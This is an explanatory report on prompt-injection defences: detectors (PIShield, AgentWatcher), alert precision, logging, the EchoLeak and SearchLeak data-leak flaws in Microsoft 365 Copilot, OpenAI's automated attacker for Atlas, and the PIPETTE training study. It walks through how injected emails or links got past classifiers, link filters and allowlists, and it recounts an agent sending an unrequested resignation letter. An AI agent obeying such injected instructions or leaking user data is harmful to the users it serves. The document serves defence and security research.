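As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The last token's activations depend on all the text before it. PIShield runs external text through a model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, by default) and takes the last token's activations from one layer. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. If the probability exceeds 0.5, PIShield reports an injection. The model doesn't need to be retrained or generate an answer.

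Zou and colleagues trained the classifier on 10,000 clean passages and 10,000 passages with an inserted instruction. They then chose the layer that worked best on held-out examples. No layer worked well in a version of Llama without instruction training, which supports their explanation of why the method works.

PIShield wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean passages on average across six datasets and missed 1.4% of injections across eight. Each check took 0.033 seconds. Four fine-tuned text classifiers took 0.012 to 0.014 seconds but had much higher error rates. ProtectAI's, for example, caught every attack in one dataset and none in three others. This unevenness is consistent with what Akinrele and Gowda found with LLM Guard.

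The 0.5% false-positive rate depends on the clean text used in the test, which came mostly from collections of questions and reading passages that rarely contain instructions. PIShield detects the presence of an instruction, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag data that legitimately contains one. Business email is full of instructions, such as a supplier's "please confirm the delivery date by Friday", so the false-positive rate is likely to be higher for an email assistant.

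Zou and colleagues also tested PIShield against an adaptive attack, which is revised in response to the defence it meets. The simulated attacker knew all the details of the detector and used an optimisation program to evade it while still controlling the model. PIShield missed at most 2% of these attacks. The researchers suggest that the attacker's two aims conflict, since text that a model will obey has to resemble an instruction. This is plausible, but the test used a single optimisation method for 100 rounds, and the people who ran it had designed the defence, so the result is weak evidence of how PIShield would perform against a patient outsider.

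### A monitor that traces an action to its source

Both kinds of classifier judge text before the model acts on it. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the action an agent is about to take and looks for the text that led to it. Suppose the email assistant is about to send a message to an unfamiliar address. AgentWatcher gives a language model the user's task, the retrieved emails and the proposed action, then measures attention, the weight the model gives each earlier token when it processes the action.

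AgentWatcher finds the three short stretches of text with the highest average attention and keeps them, along with the 150 tokens before each and the 50 after. This reduces a long mailbox to about 630 tokens. A second language model, the monitor, receives these excerpts with the task, the proposed action and a list of rules for what counts as an injection. It gives a verdict with a short reason, and quotes the injected instruction if it finds one. A reviewer can check this verdict against the text, which is hard to do with only a score.

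Wang and colleagues report the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's aim. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, AgentWatcher reduced this rate from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 73% to 71%. In WASP, which tests web agents, the attack success rate fell from 31% to 2%, with no drop in the share of harmless tasks completed. These figures are not directly comparable with PIShield's error rates, because an undetected attack can still fail if the agent ignores it.

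Each AgentWatcher check took 8.2 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. That is about 250 times as long as a PIShield check, although the two papers may have used different hardware. Wang and colleagues therefore advise running AgentWatcher only before risky actions. For example, a coding agent could read files and run tests without a check, but a shell command or a request for credentials would trigger one.

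The written rules can also be wrong. One exempts content from a source the user named, so if the user asks for a summary of the supplier's emails, instructions in those emails do not count as an injection. Without such a rule, the monitor would stop many legitimate tasks, but anyone who takes over the supplier's account gets the same exemption. The monitor also flagged a harmless email in which one person asked another to buy a light bulb through her account, because the agent's task was to buy a pencil set. The email contained a password and requested a payment the user had not mentioned, so a human reviewer might well have flagged it too.

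On a code-completion task, adaptive attacks succeeded against AgentWatcher 3% to 9% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for ordinary attacks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that defending against strong adaptive attacks remains very difficult.

### A precision of less than 1%

Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are injections, and its detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 95 injections but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs. Of the 10,094 alerts, 95 are real, so the precision is about 0.9%. The same imbalance affects scans of the public web, where injected pages are even rarer.

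If p is the share of inputs that are injections, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

When injections are this rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than recall. Raising recall to 100% would add five true alerts and leave precision at about 1%. For half of the alerts to be real at 95% recall, the detector could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless inputs. Even confirming a rate below one in 10,000 would require testing about 30,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms, and Akinrele and Gowda's largest collection has 1,993.

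A second check on the flagged inputs improves precision more. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones, about 86 true and 200 false alerts remain, and precision rises to about 30%. At two minutes an alert, one person could review the remaining alerts in about nine and a half hours, compared with about 336 hours for the original alerts. However, recall falls, because the two checks together miss between 14 and 15 injections a day instead of five.

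The example assumes that the operator knows how common injections are and that the test rates hold on live traffic. The second assumption can fail badly. On Qualifire, the best detector that Akinrele and Gowda trained had a recall of 12% at a 1% false-positive rate, which in the example would mean 12 true alerts among about 10,000.

It also assumes that the second check flags only 2% of the harmless inputs that the first one flagged. These inputs are harder than average to classify, because one detector has already misclassified them. Two text classifiers with similar training data will tend to make the same mistakes, and if the second flagged 20% of these inputs, precision would be about 4%. A second check should therefore use different evidence. AgentWatcher uses the user's task and the proposed action, which a text classifier does not receive, so it complements a text classifier better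 than a second one would. Nobody has yet published error rates for this combination.

### Which checks come before the answer

The running times suggest using PIShield or a fine-tuned classifier to check every message and retrieved email, and AgentWatcher to check only the alerts. If one processor handles inputs one at a time, PIShield needs about nine hours to check a million of them, and a fine-tuned classifier needs between three and four. Either can run before the model answers, with a delay that few users would notice. AgentWatcher would need about 95 processors to check a million inputs in a day, but it can check 10,094 alerts on one processor in 23 hours.

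A flag from the fast check should rarely block anything by itself, since more than 99% of such flags in the example are false. Removing the flagged text is milder, but it can still prevent an agent from finishing its task. Another option is to continue with fewer permissions. For example, the assistant could summarise a flagged email but not send messages during that request. The user still gets the summary, and an injection that the second check misses does less harm.

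The slow check should run before actions that the operator cannot undo, such as sending a message, making a payment or deleting a file. An eight-second wait is long for a search result but not for a bank transfer. Ordinary code should still enforce the limits on recipients and amounts.

Other checks can wait until after the answer. These include comparing alerts across users, running a new detector over old traffic, and looking for senders whose emails often precede refused actions. These checks can't protect the first victim, but they use information that doesn't exist when the first email arrives.

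### What to log

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that operators should expect security failures and monitor the whole application for them, as companies already monitor staff computers. The paper proposes what to record at eight stages of a request, from the user's prompt to the delivered answer, but does not measure whether the records would catch attacks.

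For prompt injection, Zhang and colleagues propose logging the user's prompt and each retrieved document's identifier, source, author, date and search rank. They would also log a hash of each excerpt, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. They would record whether each tool output has the expected fields, data types and length. They would also record where the application placed external text in the final prompt, because models tend to give more weight to instructions near the end.

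They also suggest searching for commands in text that should contain only data, and call a match a strong sign of an attack. That is probably true for a weather service that returns temperatures. In a mailbox, where commands are normal, the search would fail in the same way as Akinrele and Gowda's word flags. An operator should record such matches as background for an investigator rather than raise an alert for each one.

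The log should also include several items that take little effort to record and make later work possible. It should include the detector's score as well as its verdict, so that staff can calculate how many alerts a different threshold would have raised last month. It should identify the versions of the model, system prompt, detector and rules, and include every proposed tool call, even those the code or the user refused. Like Copilot's audit record, it should also include the detector's finding for each document.

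Such a log itself contains private data. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel-booking agent that books a flight correctly while its log stores the customer's card number in plain text. They propose measuring the share of sensitive fields that the system masks before writing them, and recording who reads the logs. Masking can conflict with investigation, because investigators can use a hash to check whether two emails were identical but not to recover their contents. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text of flagged items only, in a separate store that few people can read, and to delete it after a short period.

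An operator cannot measure recall from alert logs. In the example, the first detector leaves almost 990,000 inputs unflagged, five of which are injections. A person who checked 1,000 of those inputs at random each day would find a missed injection about once every 200 days. The operator can estimate recall better by planting harmless test injections in its own traffic and counting how many the detector flags, although this measures recall only for the kinds of attack that its staff think of.

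### From alerts to regression tests

Many alerts have the same cause. A newsletter with an odd sentence sent to 3,000 employees may raise 3,000 alerts, but a reviewer needs to read it only once. Identical text is easy to group by its hash. Grouping slightly altered text requires a measure of similarity, which should work well for crude attacks like those on public web pages, since most of them share a few templates. Grouping by sender and requested action can connect attacks with different wording. When a group proves harmless, the operator should exempt that exact text rather than its sender, who could later send something harmful.

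What happened after the model read the text is a better guide for ranking groups than the detector's score alone, because harmless text with suspicious wording can score higher than a real attack. One workable order follows.

| What the log shows | When to act | First step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completed a risky action after reading flagged text | At once | Remove the permission and find everyone affected |
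| The code or the user refused such an action | The same day | Confirm the cause and search for the same text elsewhere |
| The model read flagged text and did nothing unusual | When the group grows or reaches many users | Review one example |
| A filter removed the text before the model read it | At regular intervals | Review a random sample for false alarms |

Refused actions rank high because another attempt may follow. Within a row, the order can depend on the number of users and the sensitivity of the data.

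Once a reviewer confirms an attack, the operator should turn it into a regression test, a test that staff repeat after every change to make sure an old fault has not returned. The test must use the input exactly as the application assembled it and the same tools, connected to dummy accounts. It should check the agent's actions as well as its words, and whether the agent still completes the user's task.

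A single safe run proves little, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If an attack still works 5% of the time, 20 runs in a row will all appear safe more than a third of the time. It takes 59 safe runs in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. Because that result covers only one fixed wording, staff should also test reworded versions, and keep some of them out of the detector's training data so that the test doesn't just measure memorization.

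Confirmed false alarms belong in the same collection. The harmless newsletter becomes a test case that the detector must not flag, and after a few months the operator has its own version of NotInject, made from text that its users receive.

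## EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot: report, severity rating and repair

In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security discovered that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send a user's private data to an outsider. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Together, published accounts from Aim, Microsoft and several vulnerability databases cover the case from the first report to the repair, and a similar flaw a year later.

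### From private report to publication

*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functions. They were looking for an equivalent of the "zero-click" attacks on mobile phones, which work without the victim clicking on anything. Once they had a working demonstration, they reported the flaw privately to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles such reports for the company's products.

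According to the public catalogue GCVE (2025), Microsoft reserved the identifier CVE-2025-32711 for the flaw on 9 April. It attempted a fix that month but found further security problems around the flaw in May. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) date the full fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited for the fix before publishing its research on 11 June, the same day Microsoft released its advisory.

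Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very long for a flaw like this. He said this was partly because the problem was so new that it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Reddy and Gujral call the patches "emergency" ones, which is hard to reconcile with that timetable. Because the flaw was kept secret, customers had no reason to restrict Copilot's access or search their logs. But publishing earlier would have given attackers a working method against a service that only Microsoft could repair.

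Nobody has reported an attacker using EchoLeak. Microsoft said in its disclosure that there was no exploitation in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Aim Security's *EchoLeak* adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Three days after publication, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded exploitation as "none". These statements are probably not independent, since Microsoft can see far more of Copilot's traffic than anyone else. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, by which they mean that it was shown to work on a real product.

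### Three safeguards and a click

Copilot answers a question by retrieving relevant material from the user's mail, files and chats. In EchoLeak, that material included the attacker's email, and the model followed the instructions in it. Private information then leaked through a web address in Copilot's answer. Microsoft had a safeguard at each of three points along this path.

The first was an injection classifier, which should have stopped the email before the model read it. The email resembled ordinary business instructions to an employee, and the classifier let it through. In Aim's own report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) considers such emails inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect and says that good training examples are scarce.

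Next, a link filter removes links to outside addresses from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed some others.

Finally, the web page that displays the answers has a content security policy, a list of the addresses from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and because that service would fetch material from other addresses on request, it passed the data on to the attacker's server.

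The zero-click theft required all three defences to fail. A working classifier would have kept the instructions from reaching the model, and a working link filter would have kept outside addresses out of the answer. The restriction on image addresses would only have stopped the browser from sending the data by itself. The user could still have clicked on a link in the answer, so a theft that depended on a click required only the first two defences to fail.

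Even the zero-click version required the victim to use Copilot. Reddy and Gujral assume an employee who occasionally asks it to summarise emails or find information about a project. The attack began when one of those requests led Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email, and it did not depend on the employee making a mistake. The employee would have had little to notice afterwards, because the email's instructions also kept Copilot from naming it as a source.

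Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft's attempts to block the attack failed because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big. Unpredictability may explain why the classifier failed, but the link filter and the address list were ordinary code with gaps in their rules.

### How EchoLeak scored 9.3

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) combines several judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a 9.3, which is in the critical range.

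| Component | Microsoft's rating | What it means here |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Network, low complexity, no privileges | Anyone who could email the victim could attack |
| User action needed | None | The victim did not have to click on or approve anything |
| Scope | Changed | The harm extended beyond the flawed component to data that other components protect |
| Confidentiality | High | Mail, files and chats in Copilot's context could leak |
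| Integrity | Low | The attacker could alter some information, to a limited extent |
| Availability | None | Copilot kept working |

CVSS gives each rating a weight. The weights for network access, low complexity, no privileges and no user action produce a value for how easy the flaw is to exploit:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

A separate formula combines the losses of confidentiality and integrity into an impact value, which is 4.7 here. When the scope has changed, CVSS multiplies the sum by 1.08 and rounds up:

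score = 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

If the attack had needed a click, the last 0.85 in the first formula would be 0.62, and the score would be 8.2. By this measure, the gap in the address list added 1.1 points.

The US government's National Vulnerability Database scored EchoLeak 7.5. Its ratings for access, user action and confidentiality match Microsoft's, but it lists the scope as unchanged and the loss of integrity as none. Its impact value is 3.6, and without the multiplier the score is 3.9 + 3.6. GCVE reproduces both ratings without reasons for either. The disagreement about scope may depend on whether Copilot and the user's mailbox count as one system or two. Microsoft's rating is defensible, since a mailbox has its own access rules and EchoLeak let an outsider get around them through Copilot.

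The case for any loss of integrity is weaker, because the attack changed an answer but no stored data. Aim's claim of a "complete compromise of Copilot data integrity" does not match either rating. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists only the 9.3 rating, so the severity a security team sees depends on which entry it reads.

CISA recorded three judgements instead of a score: there was no exploitation, an attacker could automate the attack, and the technical impact was total. These may be more useful than a score for triage, because a flaw that attackers are already exploiting usually needs attention before one with a slightly higher score. Copilot customers, however, had no patch to schedule. For an operator with its own assistant, the components of a score matter more than the overall number, since they indicate whether to work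 on who can reach the model, what needs a click or what the model can read.

The databases classify EchoLeak as improper neutralisation of special elements, a family of weaknesses that includes SQL injection. The label fits poorly, for the reasons David C gives against the comparison with SQL. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) argues that AI flaws in general are harder to classify, report and repair because they often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models.

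### Security flaws and content complaints

A company that invites reports about an AI product receives complaints about offensive answers as well as reports of stolen data. In August 2023, Microsoft (2023) published a severity classification for AI systems to give its engineers and outside researchers a common framework for discussing a flaw's impact.

Under its current classification, Microsoft rates the severity of a prompt injection by what an attacker can do with it. The rating is Critical if the attacker can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions for that user without any user interaction, and Important if the user has to click at least once. Microsoft does not consider an injection with no security impact, or the extraction of a system prompt, to be a vulnerability.

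Microsoft assesses complaints about content separately, deciding whether they are in scope for investigation but not giving them a severity rating. The categories include hate speech, self-harm, election integrity and inappropriate language. Reviewers consider how detailed the model's response was, whether the information was available elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the model.

Google launched a reward programme for flaws in its AI products in October 2025. It covers flaws in which interaction with a generative AI system is integral, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Qualifying flaws include rogue actions and the theft of sensitive data. SecurityWeek reports top rewards of $20,000 for attacks that modify a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data.

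Complaints about content go to the feedback channel inside each Google product. *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* quotes Google's explanation that its safety teams can then diagnose the model's behaviour and plan long-term training for the whole model. Google (2023) had already excluded harmful answers that a user could easily find online.

EchoLeak is easy to classify under both Microsoft's and Google's rules. It is Critical in Microsoft's table because an outsider could steal another person's data without the victim clicking anything. In a Google product, the flaw would have qualified as theft of sensitive data. Briefly reports that one of Google's examples is an injection that summarises a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

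If a user coaxes a chatbot into telling an offensive joke, that is a jailbreak, and only that user sees the joke. Microsoft would treat it as a content issue under inappropriate language, without a severity rating, and might well decide that it was out of scope. Google would direct the user to the feedback button and pay nothing.

This division sends each problem to people who can fix it. Engineers can close a gap in a link filter by changing a known piece of code, but the jokes a model produces depend on its training and on a policy about which jokes are acceptable. If both kinds of problem went into the same queue, reports of unacceptable jokes could easily outnumber reports of data theft.

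The division works less well when an injection affects only content. Suppose an outsider hides an instruction in an email, and an employee's summary then contains the same offensive joke. The incident has an attacker and a victim, but no stolen data or privileged action, so the complaint would probably go to the content reviewers. Yet the classifier failed in the same way as in EchoLeak, and a more ambitious attacker could use the same weakness to do greater harm. An operator should therefore record which safeguard failed as well as the outcome, and copy any such report to its security staff.

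Another weakness is that Microsoft's unrated list includes both profanity and non-public information about chemical or nuclear weapons. Reviewers presumably don't treat the two as equally urgent, but an outside researcher can't tell from the classification. Microsoft describes the lack of severity ratings as its approach "at this stage".

### Microsoft's layers of defence

After EchoLeak, Microsoft published an account of its defences. It divides them into probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which are fixed rules in ordinary code that guarantee a particular attack will fail.

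Spotlighting is a probabilistic defence that marks untrusted text in one of three ways. The system prompt includes an instruction not to follow commands in marked text. Delimiting puts a randomised marker before and after the text. Datamarking inserts a special character throughout it, for example between all the words. Encoding converts it into a standard code that the model can read but looks nothing like the user's own words.

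*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines et al., 2024) introduced the technique and tested it on GPT models of the time. It reduced the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%, with little effect on the models' ordinary tasks. Results from those older models do not predict how today's Copilot would perform. Even a 2% rate would not stop a persistent attacker. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker who made 50 would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

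Reddy and Gujral believe marking external text could have blocked EchoLeak. They call this a hard separation, but the marks, like role tags, work only as well as the model has learned to follow them.

Prompt Shields is a classifier that detects prompt injections. Microsoft trained it on known techniques in several languages and continues to update it. When it flags a text, the application must block the text or respond in some other way, and security staff can compare the alert with others in Microsoft Defender. Like other detectors, it can raise false alarms and miss unfamiliar attacks. To collect such attacks, Microsoft held a public contest in which more than 800 participants tried to defeat its defences, then released the resulting set of over 370,000 prompts.

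The remaining layers limit what a successful injection can do. Administrators can label files as sensitive and prevent Copilot from summarising them. In Outlook, Copilot can write a draft, but the user must approve and send it. Microsoft also blocks known ways to leak data. Johann Rehberger, an outside researcher, showed that an injection could leak data through an image in an answer. Microsoft then blocked that route and took similar steps against certain untrusted links.

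| Control | Kind | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Probabilistic | No function, though some forms of marking can make the model worse at its task |
| Prompt Shields | Probabilistic | Harmless emails that it wrongly flags, if the application blocks them |
| Limits on labelled files | Fixed | Summaries of those files |
| Exclusion of outside email | Fixed | Help with messages from customers and suppliers |
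| User's approval | Fixed request, fallible user | Time, and any task that should run unattended |
| Blocks on images and links | Fixed | Outside pictures and useful links in answers |

A fixed control removes a function permanently, even though attacks are absent on most days. A probabilistic control usually leaves the function available but occasionally blocks legitimate content or misses an attack. Fixed controls therefore suit functions that users would hardly miss. Most people can do without external images in an email summary, but an assistant that ignores external email is of little use to a sales department.

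Accounts differ on whether organisations could exclude outside email before the repair. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no setting available to administrators could have prevented EchoLeak. Aim says in its FAQ that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Both statements could be true at different times, since Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications.

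Asking the user for approval would not have prevented EchoLeak, because the data left when the browser displayed an answer, and Copilot took no action that required approval. The two fixed blocks in its path also failed, because a fixed control guarantees only what its rule covers and both rules had gaps. Once such a gap is found, engineers can close it completely and write a test to confirm that it stays closed, whereas retraining a classifier only makes similar misses less frequent.

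These gaps also limit what an operator gains by adding layers. If three safeguards each stopped 95% of attacks and failed independently, only one attack in 8,000 would get past all three. That figure applies to attackers who try things at random, but Aim's researchers studied Copilot for three months and looked for each gap in turn. Against someone who already knows the gaps in the link filter and the address list, only the classifier can still stop an attack.

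### SearchLeak, a year later

On 15 June 2026, the security company Varonis published a second way to steal data through Copilot, using the search function of its business version. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and Copilot then searches the victim's mail and files and leaks what it finds. Microsoft had already repaired the flaw. Its advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), records no exploitation and requires no action from customers.

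Like EchoLeak, SearchLeak depended on three weaknesses, and Varonis argues that each was necessary.

| Point of control | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming instructions | A classifier missed an instruction in an email | The search page accepted an instruction from a link as the user's own request |
| Contents of the answer | A filter did not recognise every form of link | A filter acted only after the browser had begun to display the answer |
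| Outside addresses | A Teams service on the allowed list fetched from an outside address | A Bing service on the allowed list did the same |

SearchLeak has features of both direct and indirect injection. The attacker wrote the instruction, but the application received it as if the user had typed it. Spotlighting does not protect against this, because it marks only text that the application identifies as external.

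Both flaws share the weakness in the bottom row, although the service differs. Ravia's report reproduces the list of addresses from which Copilot's page could load images in early 2025, and Bing's address is already on it. The 2025 repair evidently did not deal with every allowed service that would fetch from an outside address on request. Either nobody checked Bing for this behaviour, or whoever checked missed it. Microsoft says it responds to reports by looking for variants and protecting against the general class of problem. It may well have done so here, but the search was incomplete at this point in the chain.

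Something similar happened with the search page. Varonis had already used a link to give instructions to Copilot Personal, the consumer version, in an attack it called Reprompt. Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Varonis was surprised that the same technique worked in the business version, which was supposed to have stronger safeguards.

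SearchLeak needed a click and EchoLeak did not, but it is doubtful that this difference shows progress. The security company STAR Labs lists two more flaws through which Copilot could disclose information without any user action. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) has the same 9.3 score and the same components as EchoLeak, and its *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) has a score of 7.5. The descriptions are too short to show whether either flaw used part of EchoLeak's route.

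The scores are also a poor guide to the trend. Microsoft gave SearchLeak a score of 6.5, which is 2.8 points lower than EchoLeak's, although it exposed much the same mail and files. Only 1.0 point of that difference comes from SearchLeak requiring a click. The rest comes from Microsoft rating SearchLeak's scope as unchanged and its integrity loss as none, as the National Vulnerability Database had done for EchoLeak.

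The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that the database scored SearchLeak 7.5. The log in CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) includes an analysis that counted no user action, which would produce that score, although The Next Web found 6.5 in both places. The attack starts with a click, so Microsoft seems right to have counted user action. Microsoft still called SearchLeak Critical, although a one-click theft would be Important under its own table. The table is only a guideline, so Microsoft was free to do this, but customers cannot rely on "Critical" to mean that an attack needs no click.

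Whether the 2025 repair addressed the class depends on how broadly the class is defined. The repair closed the reported route, and there is no sign that EchoLeak itself still works, but it did not eliminate allowed services that pass data to outside addresses. Willison (2025), in a short post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, defines the class more broadly still. He regards EchoLeak as a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products that all combined access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way for data to leave. Copilot needs the first two to answer questions about a user's email, so a repair that keeps this function has to control how data leaves.

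Varonis recommends checking whether each service on an allowlist fetches user-supplied URLs. It also advises operators to sanitize an answer before the browser displays any of it. The first measure could remove some images and previews from Copilot, and the second could delay text that now appears as the model writes it.

A more general repair would track where information came from. Ravia argues that an email from outside an organisation should not be able to direct a model to the organisation's private data. Microsoft's researchers have developed FIDES, which uses information-flow control: code labels data by origin or sensitivity and blocks forbidden combinations. This would not depend on recognising an attack or knowing every route by which data could leave. But it could stop a legitimate task, such as answering a supplier's question with a figure from an internal spreadsheet, unless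 the user approved the exception.

An operator can also test for this class of vulnerability by putting an invented secret in a dummy mailbox and running the assistant against a varied collection of attacks. The test fails if the secret appears in any request to an outside address, whatever route it took. Staff need to monitor the company's servers as well as the browser, because in both EchoLeak and SearchLeak a Microsoft service made the final request.

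## ChatGPT Atlas: retraining a browser agent against new injections

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, a model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf, sometimes on sites where the user is logged in. Fixed blocks on leak routes, like those that failed in EchoLeak, protect a browser agent less than an email assistant, because a browser agent is supposed to visit outside addresses and send text to them. Its safety therefore depends heavily on whether the model ignores injected instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trains the model to ignore them. OpenAI published it in December, shortly after finding a new class of attacks in its own tests and giving all Atlas users a retrained model.

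### An attacker model with a simulator

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections against the Atlas agent. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely. An attack on a browser agent may succeed only after dozens of steps, when the agent sends an email or transfers money. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it can work with such late and infrequent rewards.

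Before the attacker model finalizes an injection, it can send a draft to a simulator. The simulator runs the Atlas agent as if it had come across the text and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker model then revises the draft and tests it again, usually several times. OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning, so the attacker model has information that outside attackers lack.

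In OpenAI's example, the attacker model put an email containing an instruction in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent opened the email, treated the instruction as authoritative, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. It never wrote the reply. A rule against sending mail would have prevented this, but the user would have lost a useful function. Allowing mail only to known contacts probably would not have helped, since most people's contacts include their boss.

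OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing the attacks that currently succeed, to teach it to ignore injections and carry on with the user's task. Staff also search the recorded attacks for weaknesses in safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions that accompany each request. If they see outsiders using a new technique, they can imitate it and put it through the same process.

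The December update strengthened the safeguards around the model as well as the model itself, but OpenAI does not specify how. OpenAI says the agent was already designed to ask for confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email. It does not mention such a request in its account of the resignation letter, so it is unclear whether the user would have had a chance to stop it.

### What OpenAI left out

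OpenAI gave no attack success rate for the agent before or after the update, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much the retraining helped. It also did not publish the number of attacks it trained on, the effect on ordinary tasks, or the time from discovery to release. That time matters because OpenAI justifies the process by saying it can find and repair weaknesses before outsiders exploit them.

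The evidence is better for the attacking half of the process. OpenAI later built a stronger automated attacker, GPT-Red, and tested it in a copy of a published contest whose scenarios it had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios against the model GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13%. Such an attacker is useful only if training the agent on the attacks it finds also protects the agent against other people's attacks.

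OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", which is close to David C's view. The company's stated goal is to make attacks more difficult and costly. It advises people to use the agent while logged out of their accounts where possible, and to give it narrow tasks instead of asking it to take whatever action their email requires.

### Does a larger collection of attacks give a better defence?

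*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a tool that finds more attacks provides better training material. The study ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small open models on 560 simulated tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

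The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested both versions on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three kinds of attack that neither had trained on. Two were adaptive, with up to about 250 attempts per task. The worst-case rate, which is the highest of the three success rates, was 47.5% after training on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with a second training method, imitation, in which the model learns to copy correct actions the researchers recorded. The last column shows the results for PIPETTE, a tool they built themselves.

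| Worst-case success rate | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

The gap in the first row is between 19 tasks and 11. If the 40 tasks were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 41 percentage points. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

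Both versions faced the same 40 tasks, so comparing them task by task would be more informative. A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred if the 11 tasks were all among the 19, but about one time in five if the two sets did not overlap. The published totals do not show how much they overlap. These calculations also leave out the variation between training runs, and a second run on the same attacks might produce a somewhat different model.

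PISmith's attacks gave the worse result in three of the four settings, but this is weak evidence of a difference between the two tools. If they were equally good, PISmith would still give the worse result in at least three of four settings about 31% of the time. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the test was also tough, because the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already worked against the unprotected Qwen model. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often an ordinary task would fail.

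So the study does not establish that PISmith's collection makes a model more vulnerable than RL-Hammer's, but it gives good reason to doubt that the number of attacks measures the quality of the training, because two-thirds more attacks brought no visible benefit in the first row. A large collection is not harmful in itself, since PIPETTE's was the largest of the three and gave the lowest rate in every row.

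### Many wordings of a few strategies

He and colleagues attribute the gap at least partly to a lack of variety. An attack tool rewarded for every success can keep using one strategy with new wording. RL-Hammer and PISmith both encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool satisfied one such measure by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant sentences.

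To measure how varied the attack strategies were, the researchers used a language model to describe how each successful injection had redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to about 32 recurring strategies. Another model graded, from 0 to 1, how fully those strategies explained attacks from a different source. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine rounds.

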